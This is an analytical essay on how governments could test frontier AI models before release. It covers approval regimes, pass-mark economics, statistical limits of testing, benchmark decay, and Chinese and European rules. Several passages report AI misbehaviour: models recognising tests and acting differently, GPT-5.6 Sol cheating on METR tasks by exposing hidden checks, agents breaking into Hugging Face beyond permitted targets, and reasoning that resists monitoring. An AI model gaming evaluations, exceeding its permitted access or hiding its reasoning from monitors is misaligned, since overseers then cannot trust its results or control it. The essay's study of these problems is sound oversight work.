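Sometimes the government knows more than the developer. Intelligence agencies may know which weapon a hostile group is trying to build and which step it is stuck on, and they can't tell a company's whole safety team. A developer working alone would then be the one to write an invalid test, perhaps by measuring how much a model helps with a step the group has already mastered. NIST says its agreements support testing in classified environments and that experts from across government may take part. IFP expects CAISI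 to develop some of its tests for chemical, biological and nuclear dangers with departments that have the expertise, such as Energy and Homeland Security.

But outside researchers can't find the mistakes in a secret test. The same is true of the framework for the voluntary federal review, which the White House finalised in August, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, but had not published by mid-October. Analysts think CAISI is unlikely to keep sharing its findings with the public if security agencies gain more control, Hindustan Times reports.

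Developers have only some of the knowledge that regulators lack, and regulators can do something about that part. The rest, which developers don't know either, is a harder problem and leads to a more serious objection to approval regulation.

### Harms without known odds

Carpenter and Ezell doubt that FDA-style approval suits frontier AI at present. Carpenter has written a history of the FDA, and much of the paper describes the conditions its method requires. The regulator must be able to identify the product and the company, observe the tests and detect unapproved development. It also needs methods that measure the risk. With drugs, doctors know most of the things that can go wrong and can estimate how often they do. For example, toxicologists have studied liver damage for decades and have standard ways to measure it, and trials are usually large enough to produce meaningful statistics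 on it.

Frontier AI lacks much of this. Carpenter and Ezell use the economist Frank Knight's 1921 distinction between risk, where the odds are known, and uncertainty, where people can list the possible events but can't assign them probabilities. They suspect that AI is worse than Knight's uncertainty, because nobody can list all the possible events. A regulator can't set a maximum frequency for a harm that nobody has thought of. Even a hazard that everyone can name can be hard to quantify, as Hong and colleagues' inconclusive laboratory trial showed.

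The product is also hard to define. The FDA can combine the experiences of thousands of patients because they all took the same molecule. When customers have modified an AI model, a report about one version may be of little use in assessing another. It is also unclear how much a model must change before it needs new approval. And a model can still be stolen after its developer abandons it, whereas an abandoned drug usually poses little risk.

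Carpenter and Ezell consider two of these obstacles the greatest: the difficulty of enforcing rigorous tests and limits on development, and the lack of well-established indicators of catastrophic risk. They say this does not make approval impossible. The conditions for it may not exist yet, but policy could help create them.

They would keep the idea that regulators learn by regulating. Officials could learn which definitions work and which tests are informative from lighter rules, such as a duty to register models and report incidents. Large training runs use so much computing power that the companies supplying it could probably detect them, which would help with enforcement. American drug law began with inspections and the power to remove products, and the veto came decades later. Lighter regulation abroad did not lower American standards. European regulators long accepted weaker evidence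 than the FDA did, and then moved towards the American practice.

Developers have since given outsiders somewhat more access, so outsiders can observe tests better than they could when the paper appeared in 2024. The odds of catastrophe are still unknown. Carpenter and Ezell concede that gradual learning has a serious weakness, because the worst harms may be hard to recover from. A regulator can learn from a fraud that a model assisted, but it might not get to apply the lessons of an engineered pandemic. For hazards like that, the case for requiring approval before deployment is much stronger, even with a poor test.

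### Writing the requirements during training

*Certified Safe* accepts that nobody can write the complete test beforehand, and has the regulator and the developer write it together while the model is in training. Although it draws on the FDA, its main pattern is the way the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies new types of aircraft. The scheme applies to any model whose training will use more than some large amount of computing power, and it has four stages:

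1. Before training, the developer applies for an authorisation. It describes the model, gives a timetable, estimates how the model's abilities will progress and agrees to safety and security measures, which the regulator verifies.
2. During training, which the regulator monitors, the two sides draw up a "certification basis". The regulator lists the requirements for legal release, and the developer plans experiments to show that the model meets each one.
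3. After training, the experiments take place, and the regulator checks the results against the requirements.
4. If the model passes, the regulator issues a deployment card with the conditions of legal use and the safety measures that must continue after release.

This answers the complaint that a regulator learns too late. Officials meet the developer before there is a model to test, and they set the requirements while they watch the model's abilities develop. If the model is much better at some task halfway through training than the developer predicted at the start, the regulator also learns that the forecasts are unreliable and can be more cautious about the rest. Comparing predictions with results over several models would build the forecasting record that Barnett and Thiergart found missing.

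But the scheme depends on tests that nobody yet knows how to write. *Certified Safe* names five major challenges, and two of them are to specify a comprehensive list of requirements and to create reliable experiments for each. Both are harder for AI than for aviation. American commercial aviation had only two deaths between 2010 and 2024, but engineers know a great deal about how aircraft fail. A third challenge is that a company might use a model internally without permission, which a check before public release would not prevent.

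Joint drafting also needs two capable parties. If the regulator's staff can't question the developer's proposals, the requirements will tend to be those that suit the developer. With CAISI at its present size, the government would have trouble staffing its part of the drafting for several models at once. *Certified Safe* treats better evaluation methods, agreed conditions for release and better tracking of computing power as urgent work to do before approval begins.

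### Tests that developers write for themselves

If companies know the most, a government could leave the tests to them, and some already have their own. In December 2023, OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework, which sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and matching precautions. In August 2026, it announced that it was rewriting the framework. Its models were approaching or crossing thresholds that largely dated from 2023, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI had found that Astra, a model then in development, might have reached the framework's critical level for cyber capabilities.

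OpenAI's immediate changes made its precautions stricter. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* describes isolated networks for risky work and a monitoring system that should raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour. OpenAI also stopped work on Astra that did not meet the new standard. Business Today reports that Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said people could not proceed with their work until the training runs met the requirements, however long that took. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the new monitoring requires about 20 percent extra computing.

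The precautions also came to cover more stages of a model's development and use. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, sets out separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release. This partly addresses Apollo's complaint about testing only finished models.

However, a revision at such a moment can loosen a standard or tighten it. When a model is about to cross a threshold, the company has learned something about whether the threshold was sensible, but it also has the strongest commercial reason to move it. Outsiders may find it hard to tell which explains a change. OpenAI said that the Hugging Face breach was not the only reason for its new measures and that it was tightening standards generally as its models improved. The breach had also brought public scrutiny, which gave OpenAI another reason to be stricter.

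By contrast, OpenAI appears to have weakened its promise on outside evaluators. On 12 September, its chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match Anthropic's commitment to give outside evaluators employee-level access. Nine weeks later, the company signed its four agreements. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the agreements as valuable and voluntary, but argues that they fall short of Altman's pledge and look like a retreat from it. He hopes that they are a first step towards fulfilling it. If they aren't, nobody outside the company can make it keep the original promise.

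Two episodes at one company in four months are weak evidence, but they are consistent with the incentives companies face. A company tightens its rules after an accident harms its business, and is tempted to loosen them when they threaten its secrets or its schedule. OpenAI knew more about its models in November than in August, so a lack of knowledge doesn't explain why it offered less access than its chief executive had promised.

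Regulators could use the companies' knowledge without relying on their incentives. They could require each developer to follow its published tests, let it make them stricter at any time, and require it to get permission to weaken them. Officials would then have to judge one proposed change at a time, after seeing the developer's reasons. They would still need enough expertise to notice when a seemingly stricter set of tests omits one that the developer's next model would have failed.

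## Setting a pass mark when the applicant knows more than the examiner

A regulator can sometimes use what a developer knows without learning it. A company that knows its product is bad won't pay for a test if it expects to lose money by taking it. If officials make the test strict enough, such companies won't apply, and officials don't have to identify the bad products themselves. Economists and statisticians have worked out how strict the test has to be.

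### The cost-to-profit rule

*Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) starts with a company that can pay $10 million for a clinical trial. An effective drug has an 80 percent chance of passing, and a useless one has a 5 percent chance. If approval is worth $100 million, a company that knows its drug is useless would spend $10 million on a chance worth $5 million, so it doesn't apply. If approval is worth $1 billion, the same chance is worth $50 million, and the company runs the trial. With 20 useless drugs for every effective one, 56 percent of the approved drugs would then be useless, even though the trial is no less rigorous.

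To keep such companies away, the regulator has to satisfy this condition:

*false-pass rate < cost of the test ÷ profit from approval*

The false-pass rate is the chance that a bad product passes. *An economic theory of statistical testing* (Tetenov, 2016) shows that a regulator who commits to a test with this false-pass rate screens out every applicant that knows its product is bad. The commitment matters because companies use the announced pass mark to decide whether to apply.

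The rule suits a regulator who doesn't know how many bad products are waiting. Tetenov (2014), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing and Private Information*, argues that good innovations are limited but the supply of bad ones is almost unbounded, since anyone could think up thousands of worthless school reforms. A looser test would make some of the bad ones worth submitting. A stricter test would reject more good products without deterring any more bad ones, because the owners of bad products already stay away. The rule also gives a reason for choosing a particular pass mark, which the conventional 5 percent lacks. One textbook justification for 5 percent requires every wrong approval to be 19 times as bad as every wrong rejection.

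In *Statistical decision theory with economic incentives*, Tetenov (2017) calculates the ratio for drugs in their final stage of trials. The table adds two simpler cases, and its figures for the AI model are invented.

| Product | Cost of the test | Profit from approval | Highest false-pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average drug (Tetenov) | $119.2 million | $802 million | 14.9 percent |
| Drug in the top tenth by sales (Tetenov) | $119.2 million | $4.4 billion | 2.7 percent |
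| Profitable drug with a cheap trial | $50 million | $1 billion | 5 percent |
| AI model with a cheap evaluation | $1 million | $10 billion | 0.01 percent |

Bates and colleagues put the cost of trials at $50 million, because a company that knew its drug was useless would choose a small, cheap trial. They estimate that such a drug has a 0.0625 percent chance of passing the FDA's usual standard of two successful trials, so the company would expect to lose money unless approval were worth more than $80 billion. Under a much looser standard, where one success in two trials is enough, the chance of passing rises to 4.94 percent, and the company would roughly break even if approval were worth $1 billion. The FDA usually requires more than this, but it approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab after one successful trial and one unsuccessful one.

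### Cheap tests and large profits

For the AI model in the table, the regulator can approve at most one bad model in 10,000. If it allowed the drug trial's 5 percent, a developer that knew its model was dangerous could spend $1 million on a 5 percent chance of approval, worth $500 million on average. Real developers probably face a similar imbalance, since they expect to earn back the cost of training a model, and running an automated question set costs far less than training.

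The calculation depends on which costs are included. In The Cancer Letter's *Reviews of Prasad's*, a critic of a similar argument about cancer drugs points out that useless drugs also have to get through earlier trials. In the critic's example, a company with 400 useless drugs spends $1.8 billion on the 360 that fail in mid-stage trials and $880 million on final trials of the other 40, and gets one drug to market. That cost makes bluffing much less attractive. But the objection helps an AI regulator only if the developer knows before training that the model will be dangerous. A developer that finds out afterwards has already spent the training money, so only the cost of the evaluation can still deter it.

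A regulator would have trouble achieving a false-pass rate of 0.01 percent, or even knowing whether it had done so. In a randomised drug trial, statisticians can calculate how often a useless drug will pass by chance. They have no formula for how often a dangerous AI model will pass because the testers failed to draw out what it can do. If a model had to pass two tests that each let through 1 percent of dangerous models, 0.01 percent would pass both if the tests' errors were independent. But testers who use the same prompting techniques will tend to miss the same abilities.

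A very strict pass mark also leads some companies with good products to decide that applying isn't worth the cost, especially when they expect little revenue, as with drugs for rare diseases. *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (Hossain, Chen and Chen, 2025) describes this in a model where companies choose whether to apply and how much data to collect. In this model, the regulator also has to set a minimum sample, because a company with a bad product always chooses the smallest sample allowed, since more data costs more and makes a lucky pass less likely.

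Regulators can also change the cost or the profit. The US Orphan Drug Act, which Tetenov cites, tried to attract more applicants for rare-disease drugs by lowering costs and raising profits. An AI regulator that wanted to deter bluffing would raise costs or lower profits. In the invented example, a fee of $499 million would bring the permitted false-pass rate back up to 5 percent, but developers of harmless models would have to pay it too.

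Applying the ratio literally would give small developers an easier test. A company that expected to earn $20 million from its model could be allowed a 5 percent false-pass rate on the same $1 million evaluation, even if its model would be just as useful to someone making a virus. The ratio includes the developer's gain from a false pass but not the harm to everyone else, so a regulator would need a separate limit for severe hazards.

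### Releasing a product in stages

A regulator could also let the developer earn its profit gradually, as the evidence improves. Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas (2026), in *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation*, study a company that pays once to enter and can then keep testing for as long as it likes. The regulator keeps a running score of the evidence, designed so that a bad product's average score is at most 1 no matter when the company stops. A bad product therefore has at most a 1 in 100 chance of ever reaching a score of 100, and at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of reaching 10,000.

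Suppose a developer pays $1 million to enter. At a score of 100, the regulator allows a limited release worth $50 million, and at 10,000 it allows a general release worth another $5 billion. For a developer with a bad model, each permission has an expected value of at most $500,000. The two together are worth no more than the entry cost, so entering a bad model brings no expected profit.

The regulator must be able to limit the developer's earnings at each stage. It could do this by capping the number of customers if the model runs on the developer's own servers, but not if anyone can download the weights. It must also know how a dangerous model would score, which is the same difficulty as before.

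### Retesting, reputation and honest mistakes

If every attempt costs as much as the first, a company with a bad product gains nothing by trying again because, as Tetenov reasons, if one attempt loses money on average, many attempts do too. AI developers may be able to retest almost for free, because once they have set up an automated evaluation, they can rerun it overnight. With a 5 percent false-pass rate and independent attempts, a bad model has a 64 percent chance of passing at least once in 20 attempts. Even if the false-pass rate is 0.01 percent, it has a 63 percent chance of passing at least once in 10,000 attempts.

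Viviano, Wüthrich and Niehaus reach a similar conclusion in *A model of multiple hypothesis testing* about studies that test several hypotheses at once. They argue that regulators should tighten the standard more when extra hypotheses add less to the cost of a study. The running score that Chugg and colleagues propose would deal with repeated testing, provided that every run counts and the product stays the same. Its guarantee no longer holds if a developer retrains its model after each failure, because each retrained model is a new product.

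Other omissions make the rule stricter than it needs to be. Bates and colleagues leave out lawsuits, damage to a company's reputation, further evidence the FDA may demand, and insurers' reluctance to pay well for a drug with weak evidence. Tetenov models a single encounter with the regulator, but most drug companies will need its approval again. Suppose the AI developer in the table expects a false pass to cost it $9.9 billion in damages and lost business. Its net gain would then be only $100 million, and a false-pass rate of up to 1 percent would deter it. But this works only if someone can trace the harm to the model and the company can pay, because damages beyond what it can pay don't deter it any further.

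The basic theory also assumes that the company knows how good its product is. Bates and colleagues admit that drug companies seldom do. Tetenov extends the result to uncertain companies under added assumptions, including that the regulator would accept the company's beliefs as reasonable if it knew them. A developer that wrongly believes its model is safe will still apply, whatever the ratio of cost to profit. The pass mark can therefore deter a developer that hides what it knows, but only the test itself can catch a danger the developer has overlooked.

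### What a pass cannot show

A product that passes an honest test without a failure may still fail sometimes. If it fails with probability *p* in each independent trial, its chance of passing all *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 3/*n*. If the true failure rate were higher, testers would have had at least a 95 percent chance of seeing a failure, so statisticians call 3/*n* the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) credits the formula to Hanley and recommends it to surgeons reading reports of operations with no complications. The formula works for samples larger than about 30.

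If none of the 3,000 patients in a trial suffers liver failure, the bound on its rate is 1 in 1,000, so the drug could still cause 1,000 cases among a million users. Many drugs go on sale with less evidence than that. For long-term treatment of conditions that don't threaten life, the FDA's *Premarketing Risk Assessment* (2005) generally recommends giving the drug to 1,500 people before approval, including 300 to 600 for six months and 100 for a year. With 100 people, the bound for a harm that takes a year to develop is 3 percent. The FDA noted in slides from 2024 that companies usually choose the size of a trial to detect the drug's benefits, not its risks.

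*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that the same formula applies to parts of a sample. If only 150 of the 3,000 patients are over 80, the bound for that age group is 1 in 50. If an AI developer runs 3,000 test prompts and 60 of them are in Welsh, the bound for Welsh is 1 in 20.

If a model fails once in 100,000 runs, testers who run it 3,000 times have only a 3 percent chance of seeing a failure. They would need 300,000 runs without a failure to show with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is at most 1 in 100,000. Even at that rate, a model that customers ran ten million times a day could fail 100 times a day.

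AI testers have an advantage over drug companies here, because running a computer program 300,000 times is much easier than recruiting 300,000 patients. At ten cents a run, the runs would cost $30,000. But some tasks take an AI agent hours, and a trial of whether novices can make a virus needs human participants. Testers also have to notice each failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises readers of such reviews to ask how thoroughly a study looked for harm before trusting a count of zero. If a checking program catches only half of a model's failures, testers need 600,000 runs with no detected failures to reach the same bound.

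Some harms also happen without the product. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, a study of a painkiller already on sale, calculated that no liver problems in 1,250 patients would put the rate below 2.4 per 1,000. But about 16 of those patients were expected to have liver problems even without the drug, so the study added a comparison group.

### Correlated failures and deliberate attacks

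The 3/*n* bound holds only if the trials are independent. Each patient in a drug trial has a different body, and one patient's liver failure doesn't usually make another's more likely. But runs of an AI model all use the same weights. If testers write 100 scenarios and reword each one 3,000 times, they have 300,000 runs, but all the versions of a scenario may pass or fail together. In the worst case, the runs provide only as much evidence as 100 independent trials, and the bound is 3 percent instead of 1 in 100,000.

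Failures can also come in clusters after release. A change to a popular website might confuse every copy of an AI agent on the same day, so a model that fails once in 100,000 runs on average might run for months without failing and then fail thousands of times in an afternoon. In the preliminary paper *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Carpenter (2024) writes that drug-style approval may fit AI badly, partly because AI risks could spread from one system or person to another.

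The bound also assumes that the tests resemble real use, but attackers deliberately use the model differently. Suppose one prompt in a billion gets past a model's safeguards. Testers who try 300,000 prompts at random will almost certainly miss it. An attacker can search for it, learning from each attempt, then reuse or publish it. For anyone who has that prompt, the failure rate is close to 100 percent. Red-teamers, who search as an attacker would, are more likely to find it, but they may miss it too.

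A regulator can measure the risk of one specific harm more precisely by requiring a much larger trial, as the FDA did for heart risks from diabetes drugs, but it can't do this for every harm. Even when a drug has been rigorously tested, the FDA expects some risks to become apparent only after approval, when tens of thousands or millions of people take it. Tests before release can screen out an AI model that fails often in ordinary use, but regulators will have to find most rare failures by monitoring models after release.

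## Why AI tests stop working

A pass mark keeps its meaning only if the test keeps measuring the same thing. Many tests of AI models are *benchmarks*, fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring them. A benchmark can fail in four ways. Models may become too capable for it, its answers may get into their training data, a model or its developer may recognise the test and behave differently during it, or the benchmark may have been faulty from the start. It helps to distinguish these problems because some raise scores and others lower them, and a remedy for one can make another worse.

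### Models outgrow the test

FrontierMath is a collection of mostly unpublished mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Its hardest part, Tier 4, contains research-level problems, some of which would take a specialist several days to solve. In late 2025, GPT-5 Pro solved six of the 48 problems then in use, or 13 percent, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of that model, reports a score of 97.6 percent, which would be 40 of the 41 problems in use by then.

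The two models did not take quite the same test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records that Epoch corrected 12 of the original 50 Tier 4 problems in June and removed seven. If nobody could have answered those 19 correctly as written, the highest possible score on the original set was 62 percent. Some of the rise therefore probably came from correcting the test. But scores also rose steeply on the corrected problems alone, where GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model, got 83 percent.

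FrontierMath is not unusual. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined 60 text benchmarks and found that in 29 of them, the top five models' scores were too close to tell the models apart reliably. Benchmarks with more tasks held up better because they can measure smaller differences.

When a model gets a full score on a test, regulators can't tell how far its abilities go beyond the test. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. The score shows that Astra can do everything in the test, but not how much more it can do, or whether its successor is more dangerous. Regulators need this information even though they only have to decide whether each model is above or below a pass mark, not rank the best ones.

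### The answers leak

SWE-bench Verified tests whether models can fix real faults in open-source software. The original fault reports and fixes are on the public internet, where developers collect training data. OpenAI published the benchmark in August 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it 18 months later. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains the decision. Every leading model OpenAI checked could reproduce the human fix or exact details of the task description for at least some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did this when given only a task's reference number. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden checks required a setting that the instructions didn't mention, and the model's written reasoning included information about that setting from the software's later release notes.

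How a leak affects a safety decision depends on the test. On a test of dangerous capabilities, leaked answers make a model look more dangerous than it is, which may delay the developer but doesn't endanger the public. A leaked test of refusals can make a model look safer than it is, because a model that has trained on the test's harmful requests may refuse those but comply when someone rewords them.

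OpenAI had a similar worry about ExploitBench, whose software flaws were already public. It built a second version using flaws from the previous three months, and Astra's score fell from 100 to 39 percent, while GPT-5.6 Sol's fell from 78.5 to 5.5 percent. The newer flaws may also have been harder to exploit, or OpenAI may have counted successes differently, so the drop does not measure how much the models had memorised.

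Models can also find answers during a test. Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, dropped a later coding benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, after some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

### Somebody recognises the test

The diesel scandal that Coglianese cites is the best-known case of a company gaming a published test. Regulators measured exhaust in a laboratory while the car ran on rollers through a fixed, published sequence of speeds. Volkswagen's software detected the test from signals such as the position of the steering wheel, and cut pollution only during the test. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that the cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides on the road. Volkswagen had been selling them in the United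 States since the 2009 model year. Researchers from West Virginia University discovered the high emissions, which had not shown up in the laboratory test, by driving the cars on ordinary roads with portable instruments.

Volkswagen's engineers had to write that software, whereas an AI model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 746 records of conversations and coding sessions, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. Given one record of each kind, the weakest models would rate the test as more test-like about 76 percent of the time and the strongest about 89 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than their company's older ones.

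Li and colleagues treat these figures as an upper bound because they asked the models directly. During an ordinary test, a model may never consider whether it is being tested, or may suspect that it is and behave no differently. The measured effects on behaviour have been modest so far. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's finding that the model became somewhat more willing to cooperate with misuse when researchers suppressed its internal signs of suspecting a test. Anthropic again reported modest effects for the later Opus 4.8 but called the trend worth watching. Anthropic also reports that its Mythos 5 often suspects a test without saying so. Evaluators therefore can't rely on reading the model's reasoning to detect its suspicion.

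Good test results are harder to interpret if models can recognise tests. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI wrote a new test of whether a model given a very hard or impossible task would go beyond the target it had permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, did so 48 percent of the time, and Astra never did. OpenAI had turned a failure into a test within about two months, much faster than a regulator could expect to. But Astra's score of zero could mean that it behaves better or that it recognises the trap. In June, METR wrote about GPT-5.6 Sol that much less misbehaviour in later models could make METR more worried, since those models might have learned to evade detection. OpenAI also found that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's when testers asked it to evade monitoring. None of this is evidence that Astra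 was pretending, but a regulator would want other evidence before relying on the score.

### The scoring rule is part of the test

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol ran into trouble of another kind. METR measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. On METR's software tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In some submissions it hid code that revealed the task's secret checks, and in one task it extracted source code that gave the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated the time horizon under three rules for scoring these attempts:

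| How METR scored cheating | Time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | None given |

Suppose a law banned the release of models with a time horizon above 48 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol would pass under METR's standard scoring rule and fail under either of the others, even though the model, tasks and attempts were the same. A legislature that set the limit without the scoring rule would leave the most important choice to whoever ran the test.

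The right rule depends on the hazard. Copying the answer shouldn't count if officials want to know how much honest engineering a model can do. But if they are worried about a model getting around its operators' controls, finding a hidden answer is an example of that skill, and METR's standard rule would score it as a failed task.

METR does not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It was also running out of long tasks, since only five of the 228 are meant to take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder. METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models, but it based this on the general trend and on other scores that OpenAI had shared. OpenAI also had to approve the published account. METR says this did not change its conclusions, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

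### The test was wrong from the start

OpenAI built SWE-bench Verified to get rid of bad tasks. Three experts reviewed each of 1,699 candidate tasks, and OpenAI kept 500. When it later had engineers re-examine the 138 that its o3 model couldn't solve consistently, they found serious faults in 59.4 percent of them. Most often, the automatic check rejected correct solutions because it required one particular way of writing the fix. One check looked for a function called *get_annotation*, a name that wasn't in the instructions.

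About 16 percent of the benchmark's tasks are faulty, so a model that hadn't seen the answers could hardly have scored above 84 percent. The best score at the time was 80.9 percent. The faults were harder to notice because models that had seen leaked answers could pass some of the faulty tasks.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, then audited it too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken, and retracts the recommendation. Some checks were too strict, and others were lax enough to let incomplete fixes pass. Checks that are too strict are the greater worry in a test for a dangerous ability, because they make a capable model look safe.

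OpenAI was judging tests that its own models take. No release depended on these audits, but a developer whose model had just failed a legally required test would search that test for faults much harder than one the model had passed. OpenAI also says that AI agents, which it used to inspect the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, make faults easier to find than they were even a short time ago.

### How long tests last, and how long rules take

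The coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified lasted 18 months as a standard measure. On a second benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, the best models' scores rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. Official tests stay in place much longer. Europe last revised its standard laboratory driving cycle in 1997 and began to replace it only in 2017, two years after the Volkswagen emissions scandal. The FDA kept its guidance on heart risks from diabetes drugs for about 12 years. If AI tests changed at that pace, they would be obsolete for most of the time they were in force.

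Benchmark writers can move much faster. On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch released the corrected set on 12 June. By September, when Astra solved nearly all of Tier 4, Epoch had a harder benchmark ready. Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* requires models to prove or disprove 68 conjectures that no mathematician has settled, and Astra scored 3 percent on it.

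Replacing these tests is getting slower and more expensive, though. Older tests used written tasks that experts could do in a few hours and a computer could mark. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) calls that approach obsolete and expects its successors to take more time and money. Unsolved problems work well as tests in mathematics and cybersecurity because a computer can check whether a new proof is correct or an attack works. But a computer can't check whether a novice could make a virus, and the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues took eight weeks to test that for a single group of models.

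### Hidden and rotating tasks

The simplest protection against leaks is to keep the tasks secret. Akhtar and colleagues found that private benchmarks lasted no longer than public ones, but they had only four private ones to compare, and secrecy cannot stop models from improving until a test is too easy for them. Secrecy also makes faults harder to find. Epoch published only 12 of the FrontierMath problems, and when it later reviewed the whole collection, it had to correct errors in 42 percent of the problems.

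Tests also have to be kept secret from developers. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and could see 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems with their solutions. This access doesn't seem to have helped. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25 percent of those problems and 55 percent of the ones Epoch had held back, though the difference was not statistically significant. A regulator still couldn't let a company pay for its own test and read more than half the questions beforehand.

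Akhtar and colleagues recommend replacing hidden tasks regularly and deciding in advance when to retire a benchmark. Replacing the tasks limits the effect of leaks, but the new set may be harder or easier than the last one. With a limit of 50 percent on ExploitBench, a regulator would have judged Astra too dangerous on the older flaws and acceptable on the newer ones. Regulators can correct for this by running some earlier models on each new set and adjusting the limit to match, which requires keeping those models available for testing.

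### Replacing the test without changing the law

A legislature could also specify in law the hazard and the amount of risk it will accept, and let a technical body choose the test and replace it when it fails. This is the only remedy that helps with all four problems, because the body could respond to whichever appeared.

The danger is that a body that controls the test also controls the standard. When Epoch corrected its test problems, a model's score could change even though the model had not. In a legal test, such a change could turn a fail into a pass, and developers would lobby for it. The law could require the body to run the old and new tests on the same models and publish how many results changed. Officials and the public could then see whether a technical correction had also loosened the rule.

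### Testing models in real use

The road tests that exposed Volkswagen worked because the cars were actually being driven on the road. European regulators made road testing part of their approval process in 2017. For AI, Li and colleagues describe a method that OpenAI researchers proposed in 2025. Testers take a real conversation, remove the AI's last reply and have the new model write its own. The model has fewer cues that it is being tested because most of what it reads is genuine, and testers can use the method before release.

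A model may still recognize the test, because the earlier replies come from another model. Li and colleagues found that the original model's style still affected how test-like a conversation looked even after they regenerated its last nine messages. The method also covers only what people have already asked for. Few real users will have tried to make a virus, and testers can't run an untested agent in a real customer's accounts to see what it does. The method is therefore more useful for finding out how a model tends to behave than for measuring the most dangerous things it could do.

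### Whether a developer can challenge a secret test

A company that fails a secret test can't check whether the test was fair. This is a serious objection to secret tests, because OpenAI and Epoch found many faults in tests that experts had written carefully. A developer barred from releasing a model because of a hidden task might well be right that the task was broken, but have no way to prove it.

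The usual reply is that only the tasks need to be secret. School exams work this way, since the syllabus and grading scheme are public and the papers become public after the exam. A regulator could likewise publish the hazards it tests for, the scoring rule and the pass mark, and release each set of tasks when it retires that set. Outsiders could then find any faults in them, and a run of bad tasks would damage the regulator's reputation.

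Publishing retired test tasks does little for a developer whose model has just failed, because the evidence it needs may come out a year later. The developer would need an independent reviewer who could inspect the disputed tasks in confidence and order a retest. Some tasks can't be published even after retirement. A good test of whether a model helps with biological weapons may contain dangerous information, and a government may never release a classified benchmark such as the American one. For those tests, the confidential reviewer would be the only check on the regulator.

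## AI tests already written into Chinese and European rules

Under China's requirements for generative AI, companies write their own test questions, but officials set how many there should be, which subjects they must cover and what share of the answers must be acceptable. European legislators specified much less in the AI Act. They set out what companies must achieve and left the methods to codes of practice and technical standards, and some of those standards were still unfinished when the duties were due to begin.

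### China's question banks

Companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public assess the safety of their service and submit a report when they file with the authorities. The original guide to that assessment is *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), from TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards. According to SESEC, a European office that follows Chinese standards, the document sets a clear standard for the security assessment in Article 17 of China's Interim Measures on generative AI. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, builds on the TC260 document and took effect on 1 November 2025.

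Both texts list the same 31 risks. Eight are breaches of "socialist core values", such as inciting people to overthrow the state or promoting terrorism or pornography. Nine are kinds of discrimination, five are commercial wrongs such as copying protected work, and seven are violations of other people's rights, such as privacy. The last two are inaccurate and unhelpful answers in sensitive services such as medical advice.

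The main tests combine a body of material, a sample and a pass mark:

| What the company tests | Size of the material | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to questions covering all 31 risks | At least 2,000 questions | 1,000 | At least 90 percent free of every risk |
| Questions the model should refuse | At least 500 | 300 | At least 95 percent refused |
| Questions the model should answer | At least 500 | 300 | At most 5 percent refused |
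| Training data, checked by hand | All of it | 4,000 items | At least 96 percent acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | All of it | 10 percent | At least 98 percent acceptable |

Companies should update their question banks at least once a month and their library of at least 10,000 sensitive keywords at least once a week.

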